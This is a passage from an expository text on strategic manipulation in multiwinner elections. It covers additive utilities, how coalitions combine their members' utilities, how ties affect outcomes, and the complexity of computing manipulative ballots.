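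Additivity can fail in less obvious ways, too. Imagine a voter who compares sets of any size, never minds an extra candidate, and never reverses a preference between two sets when the same newcomers join both. It seems that some set of values should describe her. Barberà and colleagues report that this is guaranteed only for up to four candidates. Their example with five, which comes from Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, includes these four preferences:

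- {b, c, e} over {a, d}
- {a, e} over {b, c}
- {c, d} over {b, e}
- {b} over {c, e}

Each candidate appears as often on the preferred side of the four inequalities as on the other, so adding them up would imply that a total is greater than itself.

Meir and colleagues acknowledge that they assume additivity, and they leave the more elaborate utility functions used for combinatorial auctions, in which bidders make offers for bundles of goods, outside the scope of their paper. The later papers that build most directly on theirs keep the restriction. Obraztsova and colleagues use additive utilities. Bredereck and colleagues combine the utilities of several coalition members, but each member's utility for a candidate still does not depend on the other winners. Yang also compares committees without considering how candidates combine.

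A theory that allowed preferences about combinations of candidates would first have to define a sincere ballot, because manipulation means departing from one. It would also need a new formula for the value of a committee. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* points out that an approval ballot gives a voter no way to indicate that some candidates would work well together, or that two of them should never both win. For example, a voter who wants b only if a also wins cannot express this by either approving b or leaving b out, so it is unclear which of her ballots is sincere.

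Additive utility seems a fair approximation for a shortlist, since the candidates will compete with one another and need not work together. It is much less convincing for a board or a research team.

### Safe under one comparison, manipulable under another

Whether a rule can be manipulated depends on what counts as a gain. Suppose only {a, x} or {b, c} can win a two-seat election, and the chair's ballot decides between them. If she approves a or x, {a, x} wins. Otherwise, {b, c} wins.

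Suppose a voter approves a, b and c. Her sincere ballot elects {a, x}, which has one winner she approves. If she leaves a off, {b, c} wins, and she approves both. The rule is therefore manipulable under the cardinality comparison. Under the superset comparison it is not manipulable, whatever she truly approves. If she approves a or x, switching to {b, c} loses her an approved winner. If she approves neither, switching to {a, x} leaves her with no approved winners.

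Approval voting shows a similar contrast between approvals and rankings. With a fixed order for breaking ties, a single voter acting alone cannot manipulate it under either the cardinality or the superset comparison. She may be able to manipulate it if she prefers some of the candidates she approves to others. In the earlier example with five voters, voter 1 ranked the candidates a, b, c, d and approved the first three. If she alone leaves c off her ballot, a and c tie for the second seat, and if ties go to the alphabetically earlier candidate, the committee changes from {b, c} to {a, b}. Both committees contain two candidates she approves, and the new one lacks c, so she gains under neither approval comparison. She does gain by her own ranking, because a has replaced c.

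The choice of comparison depends partly on what a researcher wants to prove. A proof that a rule is safe from manipulation is stronger if it rules out many kinds of gain. To prove that manipulation is unavoidable, it is better to rely on gains that hardly anyone would dispute, which is why Peters used the superset comparison to show that even a weak form of proportionality is incompatible with protection against manipulation. For example, suppose three voters approve a, b and c, two approve a, b and d, and there are three seats. PAV elects {a, b, c}, but if one of the last two voters claims to approve only d, it elects {a, b, d}. That voter keeps a and b and gains d, which is an improvement by both the cardinality and the superset comparison.

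A researcher can also limit which voters the rule has to protect. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues, 2022) studies elections in which voters approve parties and the parties receive the seats. Its weaker form of strategyproofness covers only voters who approve none of the elected parties. Such a voter gains from any approved winner, whether she compares committees by cardinality, by supersets or by whether she has at least one representative. Most common rules fail even this condition. Among the rules that, like PAV, score a committee by how many approved winners each voter gets, only Chamberlin–Courant satisfies it. Yet in elections of individual candidates, Chamberlin–Courant fails both the cardinality and the superset test, because a voter who already has one representative can leave that candidate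 off her ballot and help elect another.

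## How can a coalition settle on one aim?

Additive utility lets each member of a coalition rank the committees, but two members will rarely rank them the same way. The coalition can bring about only one result, so it needs a way to turn its members' rankings into a single aim. Bredereck and colleagues let every member report a utility for each candidate and propose three ways to combine these utilities into one value for each committee.

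### Three collective values

Number the members from 1 to r. Let uᵢ(c) be member i's utility for candidate c, and let uᵢ(W) be her additive utility for the committee W. The utilitarian value of W adds up what all the members get from it:

util(W) = u₁(W) + u₂(W) + … + uᵣ(W).

The egalitarian value is the utility of the member who gets least:

egal(W) = min {u₁(W), u₂(W), …, uᵣ(W)}.

The candidate-wise egalitarian value takes the lowest utility that any member gives each winner, and adds up these lowest numbers:

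candegal(W) = Σ min {u₁(c), u₂(c), …, uᵣ(c)}, over all c in W.

The egalitarian value adds up each member's utilities for the winners and then takes the minimum across members, while the candidate-wise value reverses these steps. The candidate-wise value is never higher than the egalitarian value, because each member's utility for a winner is at least the lowest utility any member has for that winner.

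The sum of the members' utilities does not depend on how that utility is shared, so a plan can have a high sum and still be bad for one member. Bredereck and colleagues defend maximizing the sum for coalitions whose members can make up for such losses, for example by paying one another. Where payments are impossible, maximizing the egalitarian value protects the member who would do worst.

They motivate the candidate-wise value with an example in which the candidates are investments, the members are financial experts, and the utilities are the returns the experts predict. Counting only the lowest prediction for each investment gives a "guaranteed" return, provided that no investment does worse than that prediction. Unlike the Mozart and Beethoven enthusiasts, who want different things, these experts all want a high return but disagree about which investments will produce it.

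The egalitarian value gives the four seniors on the jury a reason to choose one piece by each composer. With 0/1 utilities, every pair without a modern piece has the same sum. But b1 and b2 give the Mozart enthusiasts nothing, so the egalitarian value of that pair is 0. Each of the four pairs with one piece by each composer, such as b1 and m1, gives every senior 1. The seniors still have to choose among these four equally good pairs. The candidate-wise value does not help them, because no piece has the approval of all four seniors, so every pair scores 0.

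### Three criteria, three committees

Bredereck and colleagues also give an example with the same six pieces and a coalition of only two members, whose utilities are more detailed.

| | b1 | b2 | m1 | m2 | o1 | o2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose for now that the two of them could elect any pair. Neither gets anything from o1 or o2, so replacing a modern piece with another piece never lowers any of the three values. That leaves the six pairs without a modern piece to compare.

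| Committee | Member 1 | Member 2 | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Candidate-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {b1, b2} | 15 | 3 | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| {b1, m1} | 14 | 6 | **20** | 6 | 5 |
| {b1, m2} | 10 | 8 | 18 | **8** | 1 |
| {b2, m1} | 9 | 7 | 16 | 7 | **6** |
| {b2, m2} | 5 | 9 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| {m1, m2} | 4 | 12 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

Each of the three criteria selects a different committee. The sum is highest for {b1, m1}, which is very good for member 1 and middling for member 2. The minimum is highest for {b1, m2}, which is about equally good for both members.

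Both members prefer {b1, m2} to the candidate-wise choice, {b2, m1}, member 1 by 10 to 9 and member 2 by 8 to 7. The criterion nevertheless gives {b1, m2} the lowest value of all six pairs, because member 2 cares little for b1 and member 1 cares nothing for m2. It is hard to see why people who simply have different tastes would choose a committee that all of them like less than another available one.

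The choice makes more sense in the case of the financial experts. The pair {b1, m2} returns only 1 if expert 2 is right about b1 and expert 1 is right about m2. The pair {b2, m1} returns at least 6 whichever expert is right about each investment. A cautious investor could accept a lower forecast from both experts in exchange for that minimum.

### When a coalition can act as one voter

Each winner adds a fixed amount to the utilitarian value, whoever else wins. In the example, b1 adds 10 + 1 = 11, m1 adds 9, and b2 and m2 add 7 each. So the members can replace their two lists of utilities with a single list of these sums, and the coalition then compares committees exactly as one voter with additive utility would. The best pair is b1 and m1, the two candidates with the highest sums.

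Bredereck and colleagues point out that the candidate-wise value can be simplified in the same way, using each candidate's lowest utility among the coalition's members instead of the sum. The single list is then 1 for b1, 2 for b2, 4 for m1 and 0 for m2, so the best pair is m1 and b2.

The egalitarian value does not reduce to one list. With one seat, the coalition would elect m1, since the less satisfied member gets 4 from it and at most 2 from any other piece. With two seats, the best pair is b1 and m2, which are individually the two worst of the four pieces. They do well together because each pleases a different member.

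The problem can arise even when the number of seats is fixed. If b1 is also elected, the coalition gets 8 with m2 and 6 with m1. If b2 is also elected, it gets 5 with m2 and 7 with m1. A fixed value for each candidate would have to make m2 worth both more and less than m1. Additive utility therefore cannot represent the egalitarian coalition's preferences, even though every member has additive utility.

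### A plan that leaves a member worse off

Most coalitions can't elect whichever committee they like. Suppose the same two members vote in an SNTV election for two seats, where two of the three outside voters choose o1 and the third chooses m2. If the members vote sincerely, member 1 votes for b1 and member 2 for m2, so o1 and m2 win with two votes each and b1 gets one. This result is worth 0 to member 1 and 7 to member 2.

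With two votes, the members cannot raise two other candidates level with o1, so o1 wins a seat whatever they do. They can decide who takes the other seat by both voting for the same candidate. They could also vote for o2, but neither of them wants it.

| Both vote for | Committee | Member 1 | Member 2 | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | {o1, b1} | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| b2 | {o1, b2} | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
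| m1 | {o1, m1} | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| m2 | {o1, m2}, as with sincere ballots | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

A utilitarian coalition votes for b1. An egalitarian coalition votes for m1, and so does a candidate-wise one, because the egalitarian and candidate-wise values are the same when neither member cares about the other winner. Bredereck and colleagues use the utilitarian plan to show that maximizing the sum can come at one member's expense, since member 2 gets 1 instead of the 7 she would have had if the coalition had never formed. Under the egalitarian plan she gets 5, which is still less than 7.

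A different plan cannot fix this, because sincere voting already gives member 2 the best committee that the coalition can reach, and any change makes her worse off. If the members insist that everyone gain, no plan will work here. Under some tests of voting rules, such as the weaker of the two forms of group-strategyproofness that Caragiannis and colleagues define, only plans that meet this requirement count.

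The three criteria permit these losses because they measure how much the members get from the new committee and ignore what they would have had under sincere voting. Measuring gains and losses instead would not change which plan has the highest sum, because it would subtract the sincere result's sum of 7 from every committee's sum and leave their order the same. Member 2 would still lose 6 while member 1 gains 10. If the utilities are amounts of money, member 1 could pay her more than 6 and still be better off.

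For the minimum, measuring gains does change the choice. The plan to elect m1 gives gains of 4 and −2, and the plan to elect b1 gives gains of 10 and −6. Sincere voting gives 0 and 0, so it has the highest minimum gain. A coalition that wants to maximize the minimum gain can adjust the utilities beforehand. If each member subtracts one k-th of her sincere utility from her value for each candidate, her total for any committee equals her gain. Here, member 2 would subtract 3.5 from each value and member 1 would subtract nothing.

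The right measure depends on the coalition. Levels matter if each member needs some minimum regardless of what would have happened otherwise, as when several villages vote together on which clinics to keep open. Gains matter if the members could just as well have voted on their own, as the two music lovers could.

Another weakness of the minimum is that it ignores everyone except the worst-off member. In the SNTV example, {o1, m2} and {o1, o2} have the same egalitarian value because member 1 gets nothing from either, but member 2 gets 7 from the first and nothing from the second. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) describes a refinement called leximin, which compares the next-worst-off members when the worst-off do equally well. Leximin would rank {o1, m2} above {o1, o2}.

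### Can one member's utility be compared with another's?

Adding the members' utilities to get 20 for {b1, m1} assumes that a point of member 1's utility equals a point of member 2's. The members' preferences don't justify this assumption, because member 2 would still rank every pair the same way if she doubled all her numbers or added 5 to each.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes two kinds of comparison between people. A unit comparison, which sets one person's gain against another's loss, is all the utilitarian sum requires. The minimum requires only a level comparison, which shows who is better off.

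Adding 5 to each of member 1's utilities, including those for o1 and o2, shows the difference. Her total for every pair rises by 10, which raises every sum by 10, so maximizing the sum still gives {b1, m1}. But member 1 now seems well off whatever happens, and the minimum for every pair is member 2's total. Maximizing the minimum therefore gives {m1, m2}, where the new totals are 14 and 12, even though member 1 likes that pair least of the six. The candidate-wise value needs both comparisons, because it compares the members' utility levels for each candidate and then adds numbers that may come from different members.

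Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether comparing utilities between people means anything. Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem founded modern social choice theory, argued in 1951 that it does not, and *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) traces the attempts since then to construct utilities that can be compared. A coalition that avoids such comparisons needs a ranking of the possible results, based on its members' utilities, that stays the same when members rescale their utilities separately. Blackorby and Bossert report that no complete ranking of this kind both treats all members alike and ranks one result above another whenever everyone prefers it. If the coalition gives up equal treatment and asks instead that small changes in utility never cause jumps in the ranking, the ranking can only follow the wishes of one fixed member.

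Without comparisons, the coalition can still reject a committee if every coalition member prefers the same other committee. In the example, this rules out only {b2, m1}, the candidate-wise choice, and leaves the other five pairs.

The comparisons don't have to be exact, though. Suppose one point of member 2's utility is worth t points of member 1's. Maximizing the sum gives {b1, m1} for any t between 1/3 and 5/3, and maximizing the minimum gives {b1, m2} for any t between 5/8 and 5/3. Two colleagues who have known each other for years could probably agree that neither cares about the music more than one and a half times as much as the other. That would be enough to determine the choice under either criterion, but they would still have to agree on which criterion to use.

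Some interpretations of the criteria also reduce the need to compare members' satisfaction. The experts' forecasts all estimate the same quantity, so no such comparison is needed. When members can pay one another, each can state her utilities as the sums she would be willing to pay, and the total then shows whether those who gain could compensate those who lose. A pound may still matter more to one member than to another, and according to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, there is limited justification for treating utilities measured in money as comparable between people. But members can strike a bargain without assuming that these utilities are comparable. The problem is harder to avoid with the egalitarian value, which is meant for coalitions whose members cannot pay one another and therefore requires comparing their satisfaction without using money.

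Researchers often settle the matter by normalising, or putting everyone's utilities on the same scale by convention. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the reasons for doing this. One is fairness, since voters have equal influence if each has a total utility of 1 to spread over the candidates. Another is that normalised utilities measure what share of her greatest possible happiness each person attains. In the example, member 1's favourite pair is worth 15 to her and member 2's is worth 12. The pair {b1, m2} gives each of them exactly two thirds of her maximum, and it is still the egalitarian choice after normalising. The pair {b1, m1} still has the highest sum.

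The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the convention because people's favourites may differ greatly in cost, so it may be unfair to count a modest person who is happy with cheap food as no better off than someone who finds only caviar satisfactory. Similarly, if a coalition member would be content with almost any committee, normalising makes her weak preferences count as much as another member's strong ones.

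A coalition can avoid choosing a scale by multiplying its members' utilities together. Aziz notes that scaling doesn't affect how committees compare on this product, known as Nash welfare, since doubling one member's numbers doubles the product for every committee. Here {b1, m1} has the highest product, 14 × 6 = 84, followed by {b1, m2} with 10 × 8 = 80. But the comparison still depends on which result each member counts as zero. If member 1 adds 5 to her value for every candidate, {m1, m2} has the highest product instead, 14 × 12 = 168.

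### What a member gains by exaggerating

So far the members have reported their utilities truthfully to one another. But they have already agreed to submit false ballots, and a member who cares about the result may be tempted to misreport her utilities to her partner as well.

The next table shows what happens when member 2 halves or doubles all the utilities she reports while member 1 reports truthfully. The "worth" columns give the chosen pair's value to member 2 under her true utilities.

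| Member 2 reports | Sum chooses | Worth to her | Minimum chooses | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half her utilities | {b1, m1} | 6 | {b2, m2} | 9 |
| her true utilities | {b1, m1} | 6 | {b1, m2} | 8 |
| double her utilities | {m1, m2} | 12 | {b1, m1} | 6 |

She gains under the sum by exaggerating her utilities, and under the minimum by understating them. Aziz notes that, in general, the sum favours people with magnified utilities and the minimum favours those with scaled-down ones. The candidate-wise value chooses {b2, m1} in all three cases, so neither kind of misreporting helps her there. In the SNTV election, tripling her numbers would protect her from a utilitarian coalition. The sum would then be 21 for {o1, m2}, 19 for {o1, m1} and 13 for {o1, b1}, so the coalition would settle for the sincere result.

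*Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) ignores the scale of reported utilities altogether, on the grounds that a person who pays nothing for doubling her report should not gain influence by doing so. A coalition that uses payments can keep such reports in check by asking a member who claims to gain a great deal to pay a great deal.

Normalising prevents this trick but not others. Suppose the coalition chooses by the sum and requires member 2's reported utilities to add up to 15, as her true ones do. She can still report 15 for m2 and 0 for everything else. The sums become 10 for b1, 5 for b2, 4 for m1 and 15 for m2, so the coalition elects {b1, m2}. This is worth 8 to her, compared with 6 for the honest result. She has exaggerated how much she prefers m2 to m1, which no rule about totals can detect.

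The egalitarian version has a parallel in bargaining over goods. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) finds that when an egalitarian rule divides items among several people, a person can gain by understating the value of what she receives and overstating the value of what she concedes.

*A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) states that, for groups that decide without payments, no efficient rule for combining members' reports gives everyone a reason to report truthfully when the others do, unless one person dictates the result. A rule is efficient here if no other rule would be better on average for everyone before they know their own preferences, which amounts to maximising a weighted sum of utilities. The conflict arises because people have an incentive to exaggerate. According to *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma*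 (2022), efficiency requires a rule that responds to how strongly people feel, while truthful reporting pushes towards rules that use only the order of their preferences.

The theorem concerns people who don't know one another's preferences. The seniors, who meet every Friday evening, would probably notice if a Beethoven enthusiast suddenly claimed to detest Mozart, so a small coalition whose members know one another may be safer than the theorem suggests. There is also some evidence that the number of voters matters. *Overstating* (Nuñez and Laslier, 2010) finds that strategic voters overstate their preferences in large elections with many candidates but need not do so when there are few voters. That result is about elections rather than agreements inside a coalition, and it doesn't rule out overstatement in small groups, as member 2's opportunities show.

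If both members exaggerate, the coalition may do worse by its own standard. Suppose each reports 10 for her favourite piece and 0 for the rest. The set with the highest reported sum is then {b1, m2}, whose true sum is 18, although {b1, m1} would have given them 20. Member 1 gets 10 instead of 14, and member 2 gets 8 instead of 6.

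## How do ties change what a coalition can expect?

Even if a coalition agrees on how to value committees, it may not know which committee its plan will elect, because the vote may end in a tie. The ballots then determine only some of the seats, and a tie-breaking rule has to fill the rest.

### Who is certain of a seat

Under ℓ-Bloc, or any other rule that counts points, candidates who win however ties are broken are called confirmed, and those who tie for the remaining seats are pending. Everyone else loses. In an example from Obraztsova and colleagues with three seats, two candidates have 10 points and two have 9. The two with 10 points are confirmed, and the two with 9 are pending because they tie for the last seat.

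One wasted ballot can cause a tie in the jury. The four seniors' plan elects b1 and m1 by one point. If one senior mistakenly approves b2 and m2 instead, then b1, m1, o1 and o2 all have three points. No piece is confirmed and these four are pending. Any two of them could win, so six pairs tie.

If S candidates are confirmed and T are pending, "T choose k − S" committees of size k tie. Janeczko and Faliszewski (2023), in *Ties in Multiwinner Approval Voting*, use this count for approval voting and also measure how often ties occur. For each of several kinds of approval ballots, including real votes on city projects in Warsaw, they generated 1,000 elections for every number of voters from 20 to 100, with 30 candidates and five seats. The share of elections with a tie ranged from 5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, depending on the rule and the number of voters. Approval voting was often among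 the rules with the most ties.

Ties for a single seat seem to be less common. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) examined 307 sets of real rankings and found ties in 1.6 per cent of them under the Borda rule, which gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below. Under the veto rule, 31.3 per cent were tied, mostly because some of the elections had more candidates than voters. Janeczko and Faliszewski generated different elections, so their percentages are not directly comparable with these. Still, a tie for the last of five seats involves candidates in the middle of the field, where scores tend to be close. A coalition also makes ties more likely when it has just enough votes to bring its candidates level with their rivals.

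### Four ways to settle a tie

Under lexicographic tie-breaking, the confirmed candidates win and the remaining seats go to the pending candidates ranked highest in an order fixed in advance. The seniors' botched plan still elects b1 and m1 if the university favours older pieces, but o1 and o2 win if it favours newer ones. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* uses such an order in its examples.

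Lieberman and Jones assume random tie-breaking, so all the tied committees are equally likely. Each pending candidate then has the same chance of a seat, so a voter's expected utility is her utility for the confirmed candidates, plus the number of open seats times her average utility for a pending candidate. In the jury, two seats are open and each senior approves one of the four pending pieces, so the expected number of approved winners from those seats is one half for each senior.

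Optimistic and pessimistic tie-breaking describe the coalition's attitude rather than the organiser's procedure. An optimistic coalition judges a plan by the best of the tied committees, while a pessimistic coalition judges it by the worst. With 0/1 utilities, optimistic seniors expect {b1, m1}, which has a utilitarian value of 4 and an egalitarian value of 1. If they are pessimistic, they expect {o1, o2}, which gives each of them zero utility and is also the result of sincere voting.

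Older definitions of manipulation often include one of these attitudes to ties without naming it. In *On the Complexity of Voting Manipulation under Randomized Tie-Breaking*, Obraztsova, Zick and Elkind point out that a manipulator who wants her candidate to be "one of the winners" implicitly assumes that ties go her way, while one who wants her candidate to be the only winner assumes that they go against her. They connect random tie-breaking with risk neutrality, since the manipulator then cares only about her average utility.

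The attitude can change which ballots the coalition should cast. Suppose the two members whose utilities for the six pieces appeared earlier vote by Bloc for two seats. Two of the three outside voters approve o1 and o2, and the third approves o1 and m2. Before the members vote, o1 has three points, o2 two and m2 one. The members could endanger o1 only by approving o2, which neither wants, so o1 wins a seat in all three plans in the table. The table gives each plan's utilitarian value.

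| The members approve | Who gets the other seat | Optimistic | Random | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| their own favourites (sincere ballots) | m2 or o2 | 7 | 3.5 | 0 |
| b1 and m1, both of them | b1, m1 or o2 | 11 | 6.7 | 0 |
| m2 and m1, both of them | m2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

An optimistic coalition approves b1 and m1 and hopes b1 wins. A pessimistic coalition approves m2, the only one it can put strictly ahead of o2. A coalition that cares about the average outcome also approves m2, which is only slightly better on average.

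Bredereck and colleagues describe pessimistic manipulation under the egalitarian value as the search for a "safe" strategy. If a plan has a pessimistic egalitarian value of 5, every member gets at least 5 however the tie is broken. A pessimistic utilitarian value guarantees only the coalition's total. For example, the third plan in the table guarantees a total of 7, but member 1 gets nothing. In the earlier example of the voter who approved c1 and c2 but reported only c2, "safe" meant protected against ballots she did not know, and a fixed order broke the ties.

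Bredereck and colleagues leave random tie-breaking to future research. The utilitarian value is easy to extend, because the expected sum is the sum of the members' expected utilities. The egalitarian value could mean either the lowest expected utility or the expected value of the lowest utility. In the jury, every senior has an expected utility of 1/2, so the first is 1/2. Only one of the six tied pairs gives every senior an approved piece, so the second is 1/6. A coalition that wants each member to have a fair chance would use the first, and one that wants nobody to end up with nothing would use the second.

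### When a fixed order can replace an attitude

Tie-breaking with a fixed order of the candidates is easy to compute, so it would help if a coalition could express its optimism or pessimism as such an order. This is always possible when there is one seat. An optimistic coalition orders the candidates from most to least valuable, and a pessimistic one reverses this order. The coalition then expects the first pending candidate in its order to win.

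For larger committees, Bredereck and colleagues ask how much a coalition has to know before it can write down such an order. The confirmed candidates, the pending candidates, the number of seats and the members' utilities together describe a tie. Without the utilities, no single order always works. If b1 and b2 tie for one seat, an optimist who prefers b1 needs b1 first, and an optimist who prefers b2 needs b2 first. With all four pieces, an order always exists, but only trivially, because the coalition can work out which committee it expects and put the winners at the top.

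For the utilitarian and candidate-wise values, the utilities alone are enough. Both values reduce to a single list of numbers, one for each candidate, as the last section showed, and the order follows from that list. For the two members it is:

| Value | Optimistic order | Number for each piece |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | b1, m1, b2, m2, o1, o2 | 11, 9, 7, 7, 0, 0 |
| Candidate-wise | m1, b2, b1, m2, o1, o2 | 4, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

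A pessimistic coalition reverses the order. The same order works for any set of pending candidates and any number of open seats, because each winner adds a fixed amount to the total. The coalition can therefore prepare it before seeing any ballots. Combining r utilities for each of the m candidates and sorting the results takes time proportional to m · (r + log m).

Candidates with equal values, such as b2 and m2 in the utilitarian list, can go in either order. Bredereck and colleagues argue that an arbitrary choice is harmless because the coalition's value is the same either way, but the choice does affect individual members. If one seat is open, b2 gives the two members 5 and 2, while m2 gives them 0 and 7.

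For the egalitarian value, no single order works. As the last section showed, the two members do best with m1 when they fill one seat, but with b1 and m2 when they fill two. If b1, b2, m1 and m2 are pending and nobody is confirmed, an optimistic order would have to put m1 above b1 and m2 when there is one seat to fill, and below both when there are two.

That example changes the number of seats. The coalition might hope to find an order by fixing that number, but Bredereck and colleagues show that fixing any three of the four pieces of information is still not enough:

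- **Different confirmed candidates.** There are two seats and the same four pieces are pending. If o1 is confirmed, one seat is open and the coalition expects m1, since o1 is worth nothing to either member. If nobody is confirmed, it expects b1 and m2.
- **Different pending candidates.** There are two seats and nobody is confirmed. If only b2, m1 and m2 are pending, the best pair is b2 and m1, which gives the members 9 and 7, so m1 has to come above m2. If all six pieces are pending, the best pair is b1 and m2, so m2 has to come above m1.

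Pessimistic coalitions have the same problem. When the four pieces tie for one seat, the worst result is m2, because member 1 gets nothing from it. When they tie for two seats, the worst pair is b1 and b2, which gives member 2 only 3. The order would have to put m2 first in the one-seat case and outside the top two in the two-seat case.

### Why the pessimist's calculation is easy

An egalitarian coalition therefore has to examine each tie separately. A pessimistic coalition can do this quickly, even when there are very many tied committees. It needs to find the lowest utility that any member gets from any tied committee. For each member, it fills the open seats with the pending candidates she values least and computes her total utility from the resulting committee. It then takes the lowest of these totals.

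When b1, b2, m1 and m2 tie for two seats, member 1's worst pair is m1 and m2, which gives her 4, and member 2's worst pair is b1 and b2, which gives her 3. The pessimistic egalitarian value is the smaller of these, 3, and the coalition can find it without comparing all six pairs. The method sorts the candidates once for each member, so with r members and m candidates it takes time proportional to r · m log m.

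Optimists cannot work this way. Each member's best pair is easy to find, but the two members' best pairs differ, and the coalition needs one committee that is good enough for all its members. Finding such a committee is NP-hard in general.

Some coalitions would need the optimist's calculation in practice. If the chair of the meeting belongs to the coalition and has the right to settle ties, the members can choose any of the tied committees, so they need to find the best one.

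### Set Cover as a tie

Bredereck and colleagues prove the hardness by a reduction from Set Cover, the problem of covering every element with at most h of the given sets. Here is a small instance with six elements, the numbers 1 to 6, and four sets:

A = {1, 2, 3, 4}, B = {1, 2, 5}, C = {3, 4, 6}, D = {2, 6}.

Can two of these sets cover all six numbers? This question becomes a tie if each set is a pending candidate and each number is a coalition member. A member gives utility 1 to each candidate whose set contains her number and 0 to the others. No candidate is confirmed, and the number of seats k equals h, which is 2 here. The coalition wants an egalitarian value of at least 1.

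| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Member 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A member gets at least 1 from a pair of candidates exactly when the member's number is in at least one of the two corresponding sets. The pair therefore gives every member at least 1 exactly when the two sets cover all the numbers, so the two questions always have the same answer. If fewer than h sets are enough, the coalition can fill the spare seats with any other candidates, because an extra winner never lowers anyone's utility.

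Here the answer is yes, but only b and c work. Candidate a has the most supporters, four, but electing a and b leaves member 6 with nothing, and electing a and c leaves member 5 with nothing. A utilitarian coalition would elect a with either b or c, for a sum of 7, compared with 6 for b and c. Picking the candidates with the most support can therefore fail, so the coalition has to consider how the candidates' supporters overlap.

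The same translation works quickly for any instance of Set Cover, so a fast general method for optimistic egalitarian tie-breaking would also solve Set Cover quickly. This hardness holds even when all utilities are 0 or 1 and each member asks for only one winner she likes. Since the number of sets h becomes the number of seats k, the problem is also W[2]-hard with respect to k, so a small committee does not by itself make it tractable. A coalition can still test every committee when k is very small. Bredereck and colleagues also show that the hardness carries over to the choice of ballots, whichever tie-breaking rule applies.

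### Small coalitions

The reduction creates one coalition member for every element, so it leaves open whether the problem is easier for small coalitions. Bredereck and colleagues show that it is W[1]-hard even with respect to r + k, the number of coalition members plus the number of seats. They start from a version of Clique in which every point of a network has one of h colours. The question is whether the network has h points, one of each colour, that are all linked to one another.

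In this construction, every point and link is a pending candidate, and there is one confirmed candidate. There are just enough seats for the confirmed candidate, one point of each colour and one link for each pair of colours. Some members are satisfied only if the committee includes a point of their colour, and others only if it includes a link between their two colours. The remaining members can all be satisfied only if the chosen links end at the chosen points.

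Suppose each colour has ten points, numbered 1 to 10, and every member needs a total of 11. For a given colour and a link that should end there, one checker values point 4 at 4 and another values it at 7. They value links the opposite way, so a link ending at point 4 is worth 7 to the first checker and 4 to the second. If the committee includes point 4 and a link ending there, both checkers get 11. If the link ends at point 7 instead, the first gets 4 + 4 = 8 and the second gets 7 + 7 = 14. Their totals always add up to 22, so both can reach 11 only if the link ends at the chosen point.

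With three colours this takes 18 members and seven seats, however large the network is. A larger network only adds candidates and makes the checkers' utilities more finely graded. The difficulty comes from these fine gradations, which suggests that small coalitions with simple utilities might do better.

Bredereck and colleagues show that the coalition's problem is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to the number of members plus the number of different utility values they use. Two candidates are of the same type if every member values them equally, so it does not matter which of them wins, and the coalition only has to decide how many winners to take from each type. With three members and utilities of 0 and 1, there are at most 2³ = 8 types, whether 30 or 30,000 candidates are pending.

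This gives an integer program, a set of linear conditions on whole numbers. It has one variable for the number of winners of each type and another, s, for the utility of the least satisfied member. The number taken from each type cannot exceed the number available, the winners must exactly fill the seats, and each member's total utility must be at least s. The goal is to make s as large as possible. Hendrik Lenstra showed in 1983 that such programs can be solved quickly when they have few variables.

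Both conditions, a small coalition and few distinct utilities, are necessary. Set Cover needs only the utilities 0 and 1, but its coalition can be large. The network construction keeps the coalition small but uses many different utilities. The number of possible types is the number of utility values raised to the power r, the size of the coalition. The four seniors, with utilities of 0 and 1, could have 16 types of piece, though only three occur: Beethoven, Mozart and modern. Four members who grade every candidate from 1 to 10 could have 10,000 types, and 20 members who only approve or disapprove could have more than a million.

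## How hard is it to find the right ballots?

A coalition has to choose its ballots before any tie arises, deciding which candidates to help and how many points to give each. How hard this is depends on the voting rule and the coalition's aim.

### One manipulator

Suppose an election fills four seats under ℓ-Bloc with ℓ = 2. The 20 outside voters give 10 points to a, 7 to b, 6 each to c, d and e, and 5 to f. A manipulator values f at 10, d at 5, e at 3 and the others at 0, and ties go against her.

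She cannot elect her favourite, f, because her point would lift f only to six, and f would lose the resulting tie. She cannot stop a and b from winning either. That leaves c, d and e to compete for the other two seats, so she approves d and e.

Meir and colleagues prove that the following method always finds the manipulator's best ballot when ℓ is at most k and ties go against her. She finds the score of the candidate in kth place and counts the candidates with higher scores. Among the candidates with exactly the kth-place score, she approves those she values most, up to the number of seats still open. She gives any spare approvals to the higher-scoring candidates, who win anyway.

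Obraztsova and colleagues extend the result to ties broken by a fixed order or a random draw. The manipulator has to decide how many approvals to give to the lowest-scoring confirmed candidates, the pending candidates, and the highest-scoring losers. Within each group she approves the candidates she values most, and her other approvals cannot affect the result. A refined version of the method takes time proportional to m².

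Under approval voting, a manipulator can always do as well as possible by approving exactly k candidates, so the problem is the same as under Bloc. She gains nothing by approving a candidate who then loses, and she does no harm by approving every candidate who wins.

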